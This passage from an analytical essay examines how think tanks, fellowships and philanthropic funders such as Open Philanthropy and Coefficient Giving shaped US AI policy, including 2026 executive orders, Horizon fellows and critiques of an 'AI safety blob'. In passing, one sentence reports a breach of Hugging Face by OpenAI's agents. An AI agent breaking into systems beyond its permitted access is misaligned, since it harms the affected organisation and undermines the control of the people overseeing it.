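Trump rescinded the order after less than 15 months, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Advice that reaches a president through former colleagues can become policy within weeks. The next president can cancel an order just as fast, though a law would have been much harder to undo.

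### Trump's order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that came closer than Biden's to one of Alstott's recommendations. It asks companies to let the government examine their most capable new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the process is voluntary and that a classified test of hacking ability determines which models it covers.

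Several think tanks had asked for something of this kind, including the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in a November 2025 report. CNAS (2025) argued that the government was "playing catch-up" because a few companies had most of the expertise, and that existing voluntary agreements were not enough. The report includes chapters on how officials could learn about new AI abilities sooner and respond to incidents, and an appendix on funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

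The report preceded the order and deals with the same problem, but there is much less evidence of influence than in RAND's case. The two documents share no distinctive number or legal device. The order leaves the arrangement voluntary and puts the National Security Agency in charge of the classified tests.

After a year of removing AI rules, the administration probably changed course because of what the new models could do, not because of a report that had been available for seven months. The research service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Think tanks may still have helped by having plans ready when officials suddenly needed one.

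A draft bill released the same week looks more like the think tanks' work. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the Great American AI Act would give the federal testing body $100 million a year and a permanent legal basis, and would create a system of outside auditors. Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill so far but doubted it would pass. Groups that worry about AI risk disagreed over whether it was good enough, so even a think tank that had influenced the draft would have found it hard to judge whether it had succeeded.

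### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work as fellows in government offices and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen of these fellows in Washington. Critics told Politico that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now.

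Many of the fellows worked in influential offices. The three main allies of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two congressional committees (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Lazzaro called the operation covert, although Open Philanthropy had announced the first fellows on its website.

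Tani later quoted Politico's claim that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, gave his own account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he thought of the programme while recruiting for CSET, where he found that technical people had no way into policy jobs. He had no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy "incubated" the project and paid for its first year, while he ran it independently. He said Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes.

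Politico's phrase was fair for the first year, when Open Philanthropy called the programme "our Technology Policy Fellowship" and the 15 people in it "our fellows" on its announcement page. Horizon has since become a separate organisation with more donors, though Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation provided about two fifths of the grants recorded in tax filings for 2022 to 2024 (Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*).

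Horizon's rule about donors has a limit, because a donor who thinks AI is dangerous doesn't need to ask for a particular bill. Having more officials who understand AI may be enough, if the donor expects those officials to worry about it too.

The programme is still running. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms for the 2027 intake, for which applications closed on 30 August. Selected applicants train part-time from January to March, then look for a host with Horizon's help, choosing which offices to approach. The host directs all their work. Most fellows serve a year, with a possible second, while junior fellows serve six months and may work only at think tanks. Junior fellows earn $78,000 and ordinary fellows $130,000, up from $70,000 and $105,000 in 2023. Senior fellows, a new grade, earn at least $190,000.

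Zwetsloot said in 2023 that high pay might attract people who would later refuse a government salary. The senior grade is a test of that view, because it pays $190,000, close to the most that ordinary federal pay scales allow. Horizon says more than 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time work in policy or government, but people who apply for such a programme already want these jobs, and some would have got them without it.

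By 2025 most of the criticism came from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Two profiles on Horizon's website mentioned work on export controls. An official at a watchdog group called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that their funder cared about. Horizon answered that its fellows and donors had a wide range of views, and a person close to it told the Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

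The Examiner's best example is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and in 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to China. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Many people who worry about AI risk supported the bill, and the Senate put it into its version of the annual defence act. But Nvidia, whose chief executive could visit the president, opposed it successfully, and Congress left it out of the final act that December.

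Banks may have wanted a fellow because he already cared about chips. His office was also writing letters with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, about Nvidia's dealings with China, so it hardly needed Horizon to interest it in the subject. Most fellows receive several offers, so Horizon probably has the records to compare its hosts' bills with those of offices whose offers fellows turned down.

### The "AI safety blob"

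In September 2026 the Foundation for Freedom Online extended the accusation to the whole field. The group campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, meaning the researchers and officials who have tried to limit false claims on social media. Its director, Mike Benz, worked at the State Department in Trump's first term. The group's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that the same kind of people are now taking charge of AI. It describes a loop in which companies commission safety tests, testers produce alarming results, donors pay journalists to report them, and the resulting fear gives the testers more power.

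Some of this is true. Donors pay for journalism about AI risk, and investors in Anthropic support groups that assess AI companies. The group also says that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government. This is plausible, and RAND is open about its federal funding, since Alstott told senators that RAND runs four research centres for the government.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. METR, the tester that the article singles out, doesn't charge AI companies for its evaluations. The article criticises METR's chief executive for supporting open borders, which has no bearing on whether its tests are accurate. The article also doesn't show that any part of the loop causes the next. For example, reporters would have covered the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents whoever funded their reporting.

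The article's main evidence that people have moved from policing speech to governing AI is the career of one man, Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to handle Donald Trump's account, such as delaying posts by seven days, and in 2023 he advised OpenAI on grants for experiments in public participation. The article calls the Facebook suggestions lobbying for censorship, but by its own account they were alternatives to both a ban and full restoration. A delay would have restricted Trump less than the ban then in force. Ovadya is also an odd choice to represent people who fear extinction, because his work is mostly about democratic decisions on technology.

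Cruz had made a similar argument in his letter to RAND, where he described Biden's order as a plan to control speech. The order's reporting rules depended on computing power and didn't mention opinions. The closest it came to a rule on speech was a request for guidance on labelling AI-generated material and on stopping AI from producing sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. A government could misuse a system for approving AI models to control what the models tell people, and that risk deserves attention, but neither Cruz nor the foundation showed that anyone had tried.

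### When several groups share a funder

Suppose three think tanks recommend the same rule, and each has a 30% chance of persuading the official in charge, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. If one of them closed, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Each think tank therefore adds 14.7 percentage points, and the three contributions add up to 44.1 points, which is less than the 65.7% chance they have together.

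A donor who pays for all three think tanks raises the chance from zero to 66% if none of them would exist without the donor's money. The donor can therefore have more influence than all the think tanks appear to have when each is assessed separately, even if the donor never suggests a policy to any of them.

Real think tanks are not independent in this way, which makes attribution harder still. Officials may give advice more weight because it comes from several organisations, without knowing that those organisations share staff and donors. At least two of the three witnesses at the Senate hearing of September 2023 worked for organisations funded by Open Philanthropy. Matheny had founded CSET, served on the commission that recommended the same chip controls, worked in the White House, run RAND and sat on a Horizon board, so a researcher who treated these as five separate sources of support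 for a policy would be overcounting.

Coefficient Giving also pays for some of the evidence on whether its favoured policies work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank it supported early on, estimates that China's Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Supporters of export controls cite figures like this as a sign that the controls are holding China back. The estimate may be right, but an official who wants an independent check would need one from outside the network.

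### Caleb Watney and the funder's own role

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, one of the institute's founders, as its first managing director of public policy. He is in charge of its work on American AI policy, its fund for economic growth and its government relations (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney had already advised a House committee on how to spend federal money for AI research (Watney, *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, 2023).

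His new colleagues have similar experience. One adviser came in March 2026 from the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman active on AI (Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran*). Another has held posts at the White House budget office, the Defense Department and a House committee (Coefficient Giving's *Melanie Harris*). A third is a former British diplomat who later worked on AI policy for Amazon, and his job is to help "advance beneficial AI policies" (Coefficient Giving's *Pavan Chima*). A grantmaker needs some people with this experience to judge whether a think tank is any good. But helping to advance policies is closer to a policy organisation's work than to simply providing money, and it requires the funder to decide which policies are beneficial.

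Watney said philanthropy should make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and people ready to debate them. A good example is the plan for "special compute zones" from IFP, his former think tank. The government would help AI companies build power stations and get permits faster, and would demand better security in return. In January 2025 Biden signed an order with a similar bargain for data centres on federal land. Six months later Trump revoked it and issued one that kept the faster permits but not the security conditions. With any proposal that pairs a benefit for industry with a safeguard, there is a risk that the government will keep only the benefit.

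Coefficient Giving also says that part of its job is to help create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't. It did this for Horizon in 2022, when it had far less money and no managing director of public policy. Now that it has appointed Watney, it can identify a gap in policy, help found a think tank to fill it, pay the think tank's staff and talk to the government directly.

"Government relations" may mean little more than answering letters from senators like Cruz, and Coefficient Giving has not said that Watney will press for particular bills. Coefficient Giving's staff must declare ties to former employers, so he should at least have to disclose his connection to the institute when it next applies for money. The think tanks he funds are in a more awkward position, because until now they could say, with some justification, that their main donor read their recommendations but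 had none of its own. If Watney's team starts to take public positions on legislation, a think tank that disagrees will know that it is at odds with its main donor before its grant is up for renewal.
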